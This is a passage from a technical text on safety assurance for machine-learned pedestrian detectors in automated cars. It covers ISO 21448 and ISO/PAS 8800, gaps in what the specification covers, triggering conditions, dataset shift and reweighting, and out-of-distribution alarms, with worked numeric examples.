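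The step from single frames to sequences is the weakest. Salay and colleagues assumed that misses are independent, but they acknowledged that the network may miss an unusual car in every frame. In the extreme case, the network would detect a given car either always or never. The same upper limits would then allow a crash at about 7% of stopped cars, 700 times as many as before. Fog would also make misses cluster, since it lasts much longer than a few frames, but the study's data came from clear summer days.

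The case study covers one pattern and leaves the allowance for unlisted patterns blank. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this allowance on a list of American crash types that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. This would require assuming that automated cars crash in the same ways as cars driven by humans.

### Errors that change what the car does

Many perception errors are harmless. In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki tried to separate these from dangerous ones with classification failure mode and effects analysis, which adapts an established method of listing how parts fail and what happens next. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein explain the central measure of this analysis, incurred severity, in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). It is the worst harm that could follow from the car's action given what it perceived, minus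 the worst harm that could follow if it had perceived correctly. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist adds no harm if the car would brake for both, but mistaking the pedestrian for a drifting plastic bag could add a great deal because the car might not brake.

This requires knowing how the car chooses its actions, so the analysis depends on the whole vehicle. But the 2019 version covered only wrong classifications of road users, not uncertainty about whether an object exists or where it is, so it would not account for a pedestrian whom the detector misses in fog.

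*PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) extends Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that prevents collisions if everyone follows them and perceives the world perfectly. It allows the perception system to output a set of possible states, such as "a pedestrian or a cyclist", instead of just one. The car may take an action only if it would be safe in every state in the set. In fog, the set might include both an empty lane and a blocked one, so the car would have to slow down.

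The vehicle-level claim then depends on how often the true state lies outside the set. Czarnecki's talk slides, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, give example requirements. The level is 10⁻⁹ for determining whether something blocks the lane. It is 10⁻⁴ for determining whether the obstruction is a moving vehicle or a fixed object, and the car needs that answer only 90% of the time. If 10⁻⁹ is the allowed error rate per case, showing it by testing alone would take about three billion independent cases without an error. Czarnecki concluded that nobody could yet assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires, and saw its use in reducing risk further ahead.

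*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) assumes a controller that would keep the vehicle safe if perception were perfect, then looks for ways to correct the actual perception output so that the vehicle stays safe.

### How far the link reaches

Later work derives component requirements from vehicle behaviour more systematically. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, start with a dangerous behaviour, such as an interruption in braking, and work backwards through a model of the car to the error sequences that could cause it. The requirements for the component then limit how often those sequences may occur.

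Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, studied an aircraft system that warns pilots about "no entry" signs at airports. The safety assessment allowed a 2 × 10⁻⁴ probability of missing a sign. The software checks 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in enough of them. If six detections were enough and misses were independent, the network could miss the sign in about 12% of images and still meet that limit. If fog hid the sign in either all 12 images or none, the network could miss it in only 0.02% of images. As in the stopped-car study, most of the apparent safety margin depends on independence.

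Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reused the Integration Safety Case for a camera-based detector. They grouped driving images into ten sets of conditions and excluded two, including some dark city streets at night, from the operational design domain. A finding about perception thus changed the context of the safety case. Their crash bound of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame avoids the independence assumption but is far too loose to support a safety claim. They multiplied by the single-frame error rate of 23% and treated every missed car as a crash, so the bound allows a crash at almost one stopped car in four.

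Simulations also show why a single miss rate can't measure vehicle safety. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the odds of an accident rose to more than eight times the baseline when the probability of an injected perception error reached 50%. The odds also depended on how long the errors lasted. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) compared equally likely failures in different places. Failures on the open road reduced safety more than failures at intersections at high speed, but less at low speed.

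All these links ultimately depend on reliable figures for each condition, which are hard to get. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) examined lidar detectors that discard their most uncertain detections. They tested whether a cut-off chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, would also keep false or misplaced detections below a limit in another, such as rain. Some cut-offs met a 1% limit in the new condition, but only by discarding at least 71% of the correct detections.

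Even these results treat every frame as independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, as they argue engineers should, only 5 of 240 comparisons gave a clear answer, down from 168. Choosing a cut-off for a 1% limit takes at least 299 independent recordings in each condition, and testing it takes another 368. One of their two data sets had 150 recordings for both purposes, 24 of them in rain.

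## Specification uncertainty, functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

Specification uncertainty is doubt about whether the specification, the written account of what a car's detector should do and where, matches what people want from the car. For example, hundreds of recordings in rain can show how well the detector works in rain, but not whether rain was the right condition to test or whether the annotators were right to leave a woman on a scooter unlabelled.

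### The semantic gap

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between intended and specified functionality. The gap opens when people's intentions, which are often vague and unstated, cover more than the explicit specification does. They give three causes:

- The operating environment is complex and unpredictable. City streets contain road users of many shapes and speeds. New kinds of vehicle will appear, and people may behave differently once automated cars are common.
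- The system itself is complex. It combines several types of sensor and may change after release, and its technical limits restrict how it can react.
- People hand decisions over to the system. Without a backup driver, the specification has to cover every situation, even those in which the car can't reach a completely safe state.

The third cause matters less for an emergency braking system, because the driver can still brake for a pedestrian the detector misses. But the car itself decides when to brake at full power, so someone has to specify in advance what justifies an emergency stop.

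Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning does not remove the gap. Developers no longer have to specify what a pedestrian looks like, but they have to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention.

### Who counts as a pedestrian

Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person in the road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. The braking system is intended to keep the car from hitting anyone, including people this definition excludes.

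| Person in the road | Does the definition cover them? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone using a wheelchair | Unclear, because the definition doesn't settle whether a wheelchair is a vehicle | Annotators label some wheelchair users and skip others |
| Someone standing on an electric scooter | No, because they are riding a vehicle | The detector can meet its requirement and miss them all |
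| Someone in a bear costume | Yes | The network doesn't recognise them |

A better definition would help the wheelchair user and the scooter rider, but not the person in the costume, whom the definition already covers.

The scooter problem is hard to see in test results because the labels follow the definition. Suppose the test photographs show 2,000 pedestrians and 150 scooter riders, and the detector misses 100 of the pedestrians and 75 of the riders.

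| | Riders excluded | Riders included |
|---|---|---|
| People the detector should find | 2,000 | 2,150 |
| Missed | 100 | 175 |
| Miss rate | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| Riders detected but counted as false alarms | 75 | 0 |

The same detector, tested on the same photographs, passes the 7% limit under one definition and fails under the other. The narrow definition counts 75 useful detections as errors, so engineers who tune the network to reduce false alarms may train it to ignore people on scooters.

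### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, deals with faults such as a broken chip or a software bug. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with hazards that can arise without such faults. Its introduction points out that ISO 26262 assumes the intended functionality is safe, and mentions machine learning as an area where these hazards are particularly relevant.

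The standard's central term, "functional insufficiency", covers two things. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the description of safe behaviour, such as leaving out scooter riders. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a network that can't recognise people in costume. Either may stay hidden until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in a driving scenario, exposes it.

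ISO sets out a chain from triggering condition to harm. With low sun, it could run as follows:

1. The sun is low behind a pedestrian. This is the triggering condition.
2. The network handles low contrast badly, which is a performance insufficiency, and it reports no pedestrian. ISO calls the missing report an output insufficiency.
3. The car doesn't brake, which is hazardous behaviour.
4. The driver doesn't brake in time either, and the car hits the pedestrian.

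ISO allows engineers to call a weakness a "potential" functional insufficiency until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. An assurance deficit is similar in that it too may turn out to be harmless.

SMIRK avoids this chain only in its specification, which requires the sun to be overhead in the operational design domain. A carmaker whose customers commute in winter, when the sun is low, would have to address it.

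Some sensor problems are hard to assign to a single standard. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places hardware, calibration and software faults mainly under ISO 26262, and environmental problems, such as dirt on a radar's cover, under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside involves both standards. If separate teams apply them, each may expect the other to record the problem.

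*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the separation because keeping the two sets of documents consistent takes extra work. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps them apart because they need different measures. This seems reasonable for a learned detector, because when a network misses people against the sun, there is no single faulty line of code for a programmer to correct.

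### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 also divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses at midday, and the car brakes | A pedestrian crosses in front of low sun, and the car doesn't brake |
| Unknown | A man crosses with a kayak on his head; nobody has thought of this, but the car would brake | Two people carry a large mirror across the road; nobody has thought of this, and the car wouldn't brake |

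The examples in the bottom row cheat a little, since anyone who writes them down has thought of them.

Engineers try to shrink the hazardous areas by searching for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance through long test drives, and then changing the car or restricting its use so that the scenarios they find are no longer hazardous. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the usual way to design a test, which is to define the operational design domain, identify triggering conditions, build scenarios around them, and set pass or fail criteria for the vehicle's response.

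Software can help search for triggering conditions. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) presents a system that generates unusual scenarios and runs them in Unity, a 3D simulation engine. A scenario counts as a triggering condition if the simulated vehicle breaks a safety constraint at any point. In an assurance argument, the logs support the claim that engineers have tested systematically for weaknesses under specific conditions.

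Those claims cover only the scenarios the system generated. Engineers who treat a whole scenario as the trigger also still have to find out which part of it caused the failure. If a vehicle crashes in a cluttered, narrow passage, the cause could be the clutter, the narrowness or the combination. The scenarios use a simplified grid of positions, which represents hidden objects and narrow gaps better than glare on a lens.

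### Adding up the known conditions

Suppose low sun occurs in 2% of driving hours, and the detector makes 0.001 hazardous misses in each hour of low sun. The contribution to the overall rate is

0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 per hour, or 2 per 100,000 hours of driving

The engineers can do the same for every condition on their list and add the results, provided the conditions don't overlap.

| Known condition | Share of driving hours | Hazardous misses per hour in that condition | Hazardous misses per 100,000 driving hours |
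|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 2% | 0.001 | 2 |
| Heavy rain | 3% | 0.0005 | 1.5 |
| Tree shade | 10% | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 4 |

If the carmaker accepts at most 5 per 100,000 hours, the detector appears to pass with a total of 4. But the total leaves out conditions missing from the list. A condition that occurs in only 0.1% of hours, with 0.02 hazardous misses in each of those hours, would add 2 and raise the total to 6.

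Such a condition is easy to overlook. 10,000 hours of test driving would include about ten hours of it, and the chance of seeing at least one hazardous miss in those ten hours is about 18%.

Combinations can cause trouble even if every single condition is on the list. Suppose the engineers measured the figure for low sun on dry roads, but roads are wet in a tenth of low-sun hours and reflect the sun into the camera. If the detector makes 0.02 hazardous misses per hour on those wet roads, the contribution from low sun is

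0.018 × 0.001 + 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.000058 per hour, or 5.8 per 100,000 hours

That is almost three times the original figure, and enough to break the limit without any contribution from rain or shade.

The limit of 5 also needs a justification. ISO calls such a limit an acceptance criterion and suggests, as one option, deriving a reasonable accident rate from traffic statistics. That gives a figure for the whole car, which engineers must then translate into requirements for its parts. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticizes the standard for recommending this step for the higher levels of automation without explaining clearly how to do it. The Integration Safety Case of Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues is one attempt to provide a method.

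### When the specification is a set of photographs

The written requirement is only part of a learned detector's specification. Burton and Herd call the data sets an implicit specification, because the network learns from them what counts as a pedestrian.

This complicates ISO's distinction between specification and performance. Suppose the written requirement clearly includes wheelchair users, but no training photograph shows one and the detector misses them. The network performs badly against the written requirement, but if the photographs are treated as the specification, wheelchair users were never specified. Burton and Herd treat gaps in the data as specification insufficiencies, which at least gives engineers a reason to check the photographs. If the training set contains plenty of wheelchair users and the network still misses them, a different network is a more promising remedy.

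Some errors have no obvious triggering condition. Burton and colleagues give the example of a network that assigns an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a person, it assigns 26% to a human and 67% to a road sign. Engineers can name low sun or heavy rain as triggering conditions, but they may have no words for the difference between these two frames, so a list of named conditions will tend to miss such errors.

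Repairing a specification can mean changing the task that the network learns. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes a car that is passing parked vehicles and can't predict what a pedestrian hidden behind one of them will do. The paper traces this to a specification that omits hidden areas where pedestrians may be. The triggering condition is that a pedestrian is present in such an area. One resulting requirement is that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. The car now has to recognise places from which somebody might step out, so more photographs of visible pedestrians wouldn't help.

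The list of triggering conditions is also specific to one version of the network. Retraining may fix a weakness in low sun but introduce one in shade, so engineers need to retest the old conditions and look for new ones.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Carmakers now have separate guidance on these problems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. The letters PAS stand for "Publicly Available Specification", a type of ISO document distinct from a full International Standard. Its main additions are:

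- a causal model of errors in AI systems, from which engineers derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk;
- a method for refining the description of the input space, meaning everything the component may receive as input;
- a life cycle for data sets, with requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance, as well as a safety analysis of the data;
- guidance on building and evaluating an assurance argument, and on re-evaluating it while the cars are in use.

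Under this scheme, somebody would have to write, check and maintain a requirement that the data set include the missing scooter riders. The document also applies to AI that ISO 21448 doesn't cover, such as software that optimises an engine's performance.

ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument specific to each project. It states that applications are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Engineers who follow it will have a better idea of which claims to make, but they still have to show that their description of the input space is good enough.

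ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are both in force as of December 2026, but ISO lists both as "to be revised". ISO published the current edition of ISO 21448 in June 2022, and work on a new working draft reached the study stage on 3 July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 was published in December 2024.

Its planned successor is a series of International Standards. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which covers definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, which covers general requirements that later parts can refine for machine learning. The German standards body DIN lists a companion project, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, which began in June 2026. Because the new series will set its own vocabulary, a safety case that relies on a standard's definition should name the edition.

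### Is the input space well defined?

Burton and Herd examined how much confidence an argument about a pedestrian detector can support. One claim in the argument is that the input space is defined well enough to ensure that the safety requirements, training data and test data are complete. As evidence for this claim, they propose standard vocabularies for describing road scenes, a list of known triggering conditions, and observations from real roads.

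They are pessimistic about this claim. People don't fully understand what constitutes a pedestrian, so a vocabulary can describe the input space only in words. The remaining uncertainty may be severe, and engineers may be completely unaware of some relevant characteristics of pedestrians or their surroundings. On the four-level scale of doubt about a test result, this is level 4, where nobody can be sure they know what produces the outcomes.

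The weakness also affects safeguards such as SMIRK's second network, which rejects unfamiliar images. Burton and Herd note that unfamiliar inputs are hard to define without confidence in the definition of familiar ones. The doubt about pedestrians therefore also applies to the claim that such a network will catch whatever the detector can't handle.

One of the three remedies they suggest is to simplify the requirement so that the car must detect all obstacles, human or not. Nobody then has to decide whether the scooter rider, the wheelchair user or the person in the bear costume is a pedestrian, because all of them are obstacles.

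For SMIRK, this would also change the network's role. The radar already finds objects, and the network picks out the pedestrians among them. If the car braked for every object in its path, it would need the network much less, but it might also brake for a plastic bag or a pile of leaves. The engineers would have to define which objects justify an emergency stop, so part of the semantic gap would move from "pedestrian" to "obstacle". "Obstacle" is probably easier to define, because size and solidity are easier to measure than whether something is a person.

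Another remedy is to make stricter assumptions about the environment, though the car can then do less. Burton and colleagues describe carmakers limiting automated driving to certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking, or to mapped parts of a city.

The third remedy is to keep collecting observations after release. This can reveal conditions that the engineers missed, and each discovery improves the description. A year without discoveries is weaker evidence, since a rare condition may not have arisen in that time.

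### Causal models of the road

A more ambitious response is to describe the road in a form that a computer can check. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) recommend causal models of the environment and the system. They argue that these models allow more rigorous statements about whether safety requirements are complete and consistent.

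Zou, Stefanakos and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, develop a version of this idea. A structural causal model has a variable for each relevant factor and an equation that gives the variable's value from its direct causes, usually with some randomness. Their world models add rules and constraints, and describe the circumstances in which a system can operate safely. Part of one for the pedestrian detector might look like this:

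contrast = f(sun height, cloud, road surface, random variation)

chance of a miss = g(contrast, distance, person's height)

These models differ from the "world models" that many AI researchers build to predict what will happen next. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains that a predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, while a safety argument often needs to establish how worsening visibility affects safety.

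Suppose most misses occur between eight and nine in the morning, when the sun is low and small children are walking to school. A model that has learned only this pattern can predict more misses at that hour. It can't be used to tell whether an anti-glare filter would prevent them, because the cause may be the sun or the children's height. With a causal model, engineers can change the contrast, hold the children's height constant and calculate the effect on misses.

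The model combines four sun heights, three levels of cloud, two road surfaces and three distances into 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 situations. A computer can check that each has a requirement and some test photographs. Nine of the 72 combine low sun with a wet road, so the engineers would be less likely to overlook that combination.

This completeness is relative to the model. If nobody has included a variable for large mirrors, all 72 situations can pass the check while the car fails to brake for people carrying a mirror. The model's equations may also be wrong. If the engineers leave the road surface out of the equation for contrast, the model will give the original figure of 2 hazardous misses per 100,000 hours instead of 5.8.

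Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with examples from automated driving, focusing on hazard analysis and deriving requirements. It is less clear whether a team can build a good enough model of a real city. The method helps the assurance argument by turning a vague doubt about the specification into specific claims about variables and causes. Reviewers can challenge each claim, but they still can't be sure that the model includes every relevant variable.

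### Facts and values in a specification

Burton and Herd attribute some specification insufficiencies to competing objectives and to different views of how much risk is acceptable.

Imagine that the engineers can set the detector to be more or less cautious.

| Per million driving hours | Cautious setting | Relaxed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed in dangerous situations | 20 | 30 |
| False emergency stops | 60 | 15 |

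Tests can measure all four numbers, and larger tests can measure them more precisely. The cautious setting prevents ten misses but causes 45 more false stops. Anyone who considers a miss more than 4.5 times as bad as a false stop should prefer it, but the table doesn't determine whether a miss is that much worse.

More evidence can narrow the disagreement. If false stops hardly ever injured anybody, most people would probably choose the cautious setting. Engineers should therefore collect this evidence before concluding that a dispute is about values. But people who agree on every injury figure may still disagree about whose injuries matter more, for example because the passengers chose to use the car and the pedestrian did not.

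*Ethics and the Safety of Autonomous Systems* discusses a similar choice, in which an automated car positions itself in its lane closer to a small car than to a truck. This reduces the risk to the automated car's passengers and shifts some of it to the people in the small car. Measurements can show how large the shift is, but the safety case must still justify it.

Somebody has to make such decisions, and an assurance argument can at least record who made them and why. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, call for the ethical principles to be explicit. Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich, observes that governments and authorities express society's expectations about acceptable risk when they write regulations and standards. Under ISO 21448, however, carmakers specify their own acceptance criteria, so engineers may be deciding what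 risk the public should accept without realising it.

Specification gaps therefore need different treatment in the record of deficits. If engineers don't know how often the detector misses scooter riders, they can measure it, so the deficit is assessable. If they worry that the specification omits a condition nobody has thought of, they can record the worry but can't bound the effect of the omission. If people disagree about what the car should do, the engineers can often calculate the consequences of each answer, but someone has to choose one to close the gap.

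The scooter riders from the test illustrate such a case.

| | Scooter riders and the definition of "pedestrian" |
|---|---|
| Assertion weakened | The context that defines "pedestrian", on which the road claim and the test labels both depend |
| What is not known | Whether the requirement should cover scooter riders |
| How far the claim could be wrong | If it should, the measured miss rate is 8.1% instead of 5.0%, and the detector breaks the 7% limit |
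| What would reduce the gap | A decision by the carmaker or a regulator, with reasons; if riders are included, photographs of them for training and a new test |

This deficit is assessable because the engineers know how either answer would affect the test result. If the carmaker decides to exclude scooter riders, the 5.0% stands and the entry can be closed, but the carmaker then has to explain in the safety case for the whole car what protects those riders.

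## Dataset shift as a set of claims about operation

Even if the test photographs are labelled using an agreed definition of a pedestrian, they may not resemble what the cars will meet when customers drive them. Dataset shift is a difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in development data and that in operation. Researchers classify it by what has changed. For each class, an assurance argument can include a claim that the change has not happened or stays within a limit. Checking some of these claims requires newly labelled images.

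### Which factor changes

Let x be an image and y its correct label, either "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of image and label, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) × P(x) = P(x|y) × P(y)

In the first version, P(x) describes the mix of images, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given image. In the second, P(y) describes how common pedestrians are, and P(x|y) describes what pedestrians and other objects look like.

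*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) found that researchers were using different names for the same change and the same name for different changes. It proposed definitions based on which factor changes and on the direction of cause and effect. In credit card fraud, a user's behaviour (the input) determines whether there is fraud (the label), whereas in medical diagnosis, a disease (the label) causes the symptoms (the inputs).

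| Class | Direction | What changes | What stays the same | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Input determines label | The mix of images | The probability of each label for a given image | People drive more at night |
| Prior probability shift | Label determines input | How common pedestrians are | What pedestrians and other objects look like | The school term starts, and more of the objects that the radar finds are pedestrians |
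| Concept shift | Input determines label | The probability of each label for a given image | The mix of images | A regulator decides that scooter riders count as pedestrians |
| Concept shift | Label determines input | What pedestrians or other objects look like | How common pedestrians are | Long, dark coats come into fashion |

Both factors can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues left these cases aside because they considered them rarer and too hard to solve. Such cases are probably common on roads, since winter brings darker images, fewer pedestrians and thicker coats at the same time.

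The pedestrian detector is hard to classify under these definitions because a person in the road causes the image, but an annotator then works out the label from the image. More night driving is covariate shift if we treat the image as the cause, because the mix of images changes while each image keeps its label. The same change is concept shift if we treat the person as the cause and pedestrians are as common as before, because pedestrians now look darker on average.

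An entry in the record of deficits should therefore name the class and state which factor may have changed. The annotator's view suits a test set because annotators supply its labels. On that view, concept shift means that the correct label for the same image has changed, or has become more or less likely.

### Shift that comes from collecting the data

The photographs can differ from the road even if nothing on the road has changed. Sample selection bias is a systematic flaw in collecting or labelling data that makes some cases more likely than others to end up in the data set. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat it as a cause of shift rather than a class of its own. Its effect depends on what determines whether a photograph gets in:

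- Chance alone. A faulty memory card deletes photographs at random. The data set is smaller, but there is no shift.
- The image. Photographers go home at dusk, which can cause covariate shift.
- The label. To save money, the team keeps every photograph of a pedestrian but only a tenth of the others, which can cause prior probability shift.
- Both. Annotators skip dim images, and do so more often when there is a person in them. This can cause any of the three shifts.

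The other main cause is a change of time or place. For example, a model that classifies land in satellite images may learn from one season and then have to work in another.

### From classes to claims

Engineers can rarely defend a claim that no shift occurs, because no two months of driving are alike. A claim that shift stays within a stated limit is more realistic.

| Class or cause | Claim | Possible evidence | Does it need fresh labels? |
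|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The share of pedestrians whom the cars meet at night stays below a stated limit | Times and light readings that the cars log with each detection | Not for the share, but yes to show that the failure rate at night still holds |
| Prior probability shift | Pedestrians make up no more than a stated share of the objects that the radar finds | Roadside counts, or the detector's own output corrected for its errors | Not if the error rates still hold |
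| Concept shift | Images like those in the test set still have the same correct labels | A dated definition of "pedestrian" and a labelled sample from the road | Yes |
| Sample selection bias | Apart from recorded conditions such as darkness, nothing that affects failures influenced which photographs got in | Collection records and a sample of discarded photographs | Yes, for the discarded photographs |

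Prior probability shift shows why the wording of the claim matters. Suppose the detector misses 5% of pedestrians and mistakes 1% of other objects for pedestrians. The radar finds 1,000 objects in the school holidays and another 1,000 in term time.

| | Holidays | Term time |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians among the 1,000 objects | 200 | 500 |
| Pedestrians missed | 10 | 25 |
| Other objects mistaken for pedestrians | 8 | 5 |
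| Objects reported as pedestrians | 198 | 480 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 5% |

The claim that the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians is unaffected. But the number of missed pedestrians has more than doubled, which matters for a claim about how often the car hits somebody.

Engineers can estimate the new share of pedestrians without labelling anything. If the detector reports a share q of objects as pedestrians, misses a share m of pedestrians and mistakes a share f of other objects for pedestrians, then

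share of pedestrians = (q − f) ÷ (1 − m − f) = (0.48 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.05 − 0.01) = 0.5

This works only while m and f stay the same. If fog raised the miss rate to 20%, the detector would report 405 objects, and the formula would give 42% instead of 50%.

### Reweighting the test for night driving

Suppose the carmaker counts a failure only when the detector misses a pedestrian in every image until it is too late to brake, and accepts a failure rate of up to 0.5%. The detector fails for 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night. In the test, 10% of pedestrians appear at night, but on the road 40% do.

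| | Share at night | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 10% | 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% | 0.29% |
| Road | 40% | 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% | 0.86% |

As in the tree-shade example, the detector passes the test but exceeds the limit on the road, where its failure rate is almost three times as high.

Reweighting corrects the test result without a new test. Each test case gets a weight equal to how common such cases are on the road divided by how common they are in the test:

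weight = P(x) on the road ÷ P(x) in the test

A night case gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4, and a day case gets 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67. If the test had 100,000 pedestrians, there were 90 failures by day and 200 at night. The weighted total is 90 × 0.67 + 200 × 4 = 860 failures, or 0.86%.

The correction makes the result less precise because it relies heavily on the 10,000 night cases. The 95% interval runs from about 0.75% to 0.97%, roughly twice as wide as the interval from a new test of the same size with 40% of cases at night.

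Engineers can easily weight test cases by day and night, but for combinations of rain, glare, distance and clothing, they may need a model that estimates how likely each case was to get into the test set. Moreno-Torres and colleagues warn that if this model fits badly, the weighting may do more harm than good.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build a safety argument around a failure rate that accounts for how often each kind of input occurs in use. They take these frequencies from an operational profile, a standard tool in software reliability that describes how people will use a program. They knew of only two earlier studies that explicitly used one to test learned components. They combine the profile with evidence about whether small changes to an input alter the classifier's output,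 and suggest continuing to estimate the key quantities once the system is in use.

Reweighting fails if the test contains no night cases, because their weight would be 0.4 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this kind of gap censorship. The engineers could then say only that the failure rate on the road lies between 0.06%, if the detector never fails at night, and 40.06%, if it always does.

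It also fails if the failure rate within the night changes. Suppose the detector fails for 1% of pedestrians on lit streets at night and 11% on unlit ones. In the test, 90% of night cases come from lit streets, which gives the 2% figure. On the road, only half of night cases do, so the failure rate at night is 6% and the overall rate is 2.46%. Reweighting by day and night would still give 0.86%.

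If the engineers had a record of the street lighting for each test case, they could use three groups instead of two and get the right answer. But if the night failure rate rose because headlamps had become dirty, reweighting would help only if the test included cars with dirty headlamps.

This gives an entry for the record of deficits.

| | More night driving than in the test |
|---|---|
| Assertion weakened | The inference from the test photographs to the road |
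| What is not known | What share of the pedestrians whom the cars meet are out at night |
| How far the claim could be wrong | The failure rate is 0.29% if the share is 10% and 0.86% if it is 40%; it breaks the 0.5% limit above about 21% and can't exceed 2%, provided the day and night rates still hold |
| What would reduce the gap | Logs of when the cars detect pedestrians, which need no labels; new labelled night images, to check the 2% |

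The deficit is assessable, and the 21% gives the engineers a specific limit to monitor.

### Monitoring without labels

Logs and unlabelled images can show an increase in night driving, but they can't show concept shift by themselves. Suppose a regulator decides on 1 February that scooter riders count as pedestrians. Images from January and February look alike, and the detector responds to them in the same way, but its miss rate under the new definition rises from 5.0% to 8.1%, using the test figures from the scooter example.

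Any monitor without labels can use only the images and the detector's outputs, which are themselves calculated from the images. The chance of an alarm therefore depends only on P(x). On the annotator's view, concept shift changes P(y|x) but not P(x), so it doesn't change the chance of an alarm.

Engineers would hear about a new regulation, but other changes are easier to miss. Suppose dark upright shapes appear in some images at dusk, and the detector ignores them because only 30% are people. Then the council removes some posts and opens a bus stop. The shapes are as common as before and look the same, but 60% of them are now people. For every 1,000 shapes, the detector now misses 600 people instead of 300.

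Adding location to the inputs, using a map of bus stops, would make part of this change visible as a change in the mix of inputs. The engineers would still need labels to find out how many of the shapes were people, but a modest number can be enough. If the detector missed 8.1% of 1,000 newly labelled people, the 95% interval for the miss rate would run from about 6.4% to 9.8%, well above the old 5.0%.

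When the images do change, engineers may be able to estimate the effect on errors without new labels. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* demonstrates one method, which it presents as a check on scope compliance:

1. Before release, engineers take labelled images and corrupt some of them, for instance with blur or artificial fog. In the demonstration, they formed 1,500 batches of 50 images.
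2. For each batch, they measure the model's error rate and the statistical distance between the batch and the training data, using features from inside the network.
3. They fit a curve that relates distance to error.
4. In operation, the software measures the distance for a new, unlabelled batch and uses the curve to estimate the error.

The demonstration included a person detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The estimated error was between 1% and 15% for ten batches from COCO, and between 43% and 47% for ten batches from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes.

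The method separates the two collections clearly. The demonstration doesn't compare the estimates for Cityscapes with the detector's measured error there, so it is weak evidence that the figure of about 44% is right. The curve came from artificially corrupted images, and street scenes differ from everyday photographs in other ways too.

An alarm also has to lead to action. Burton and Herd outline an argument with one claim about technical measures that detect shift and another about the procedures that follow, such as restricting the use of the cars or updating the model.

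### Alarms for single images

A statistic computed over a batch of 50 images comes too late to protect a pedestrian already in the road. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag individual images that are unlike the training data, so the system can respond at once. SMIRK's second network does this to reject unfamiliar images.

Burton and Herd examine assurance arguments that rely on such alarms and raise a doubt about each of the three types of assertion: context, evidence and inference.

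The doubt about context is whether unfamiliar images will occur on the road and contribute measurably to failures. To resolve it, engineers need to define "familiar", which is hard to do for open roads.

Theory supports this caution. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied learners that train only on familiar examples. They showed that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap without restriction, no such learner is guaranteed to get as close as desired to the best available detector for every possible set of unfamiliar inputs, even with more training examples.

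Ruling out overlap is not enough in general either. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, it is enough only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition in principle, but there are too many possible images for this to help much. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

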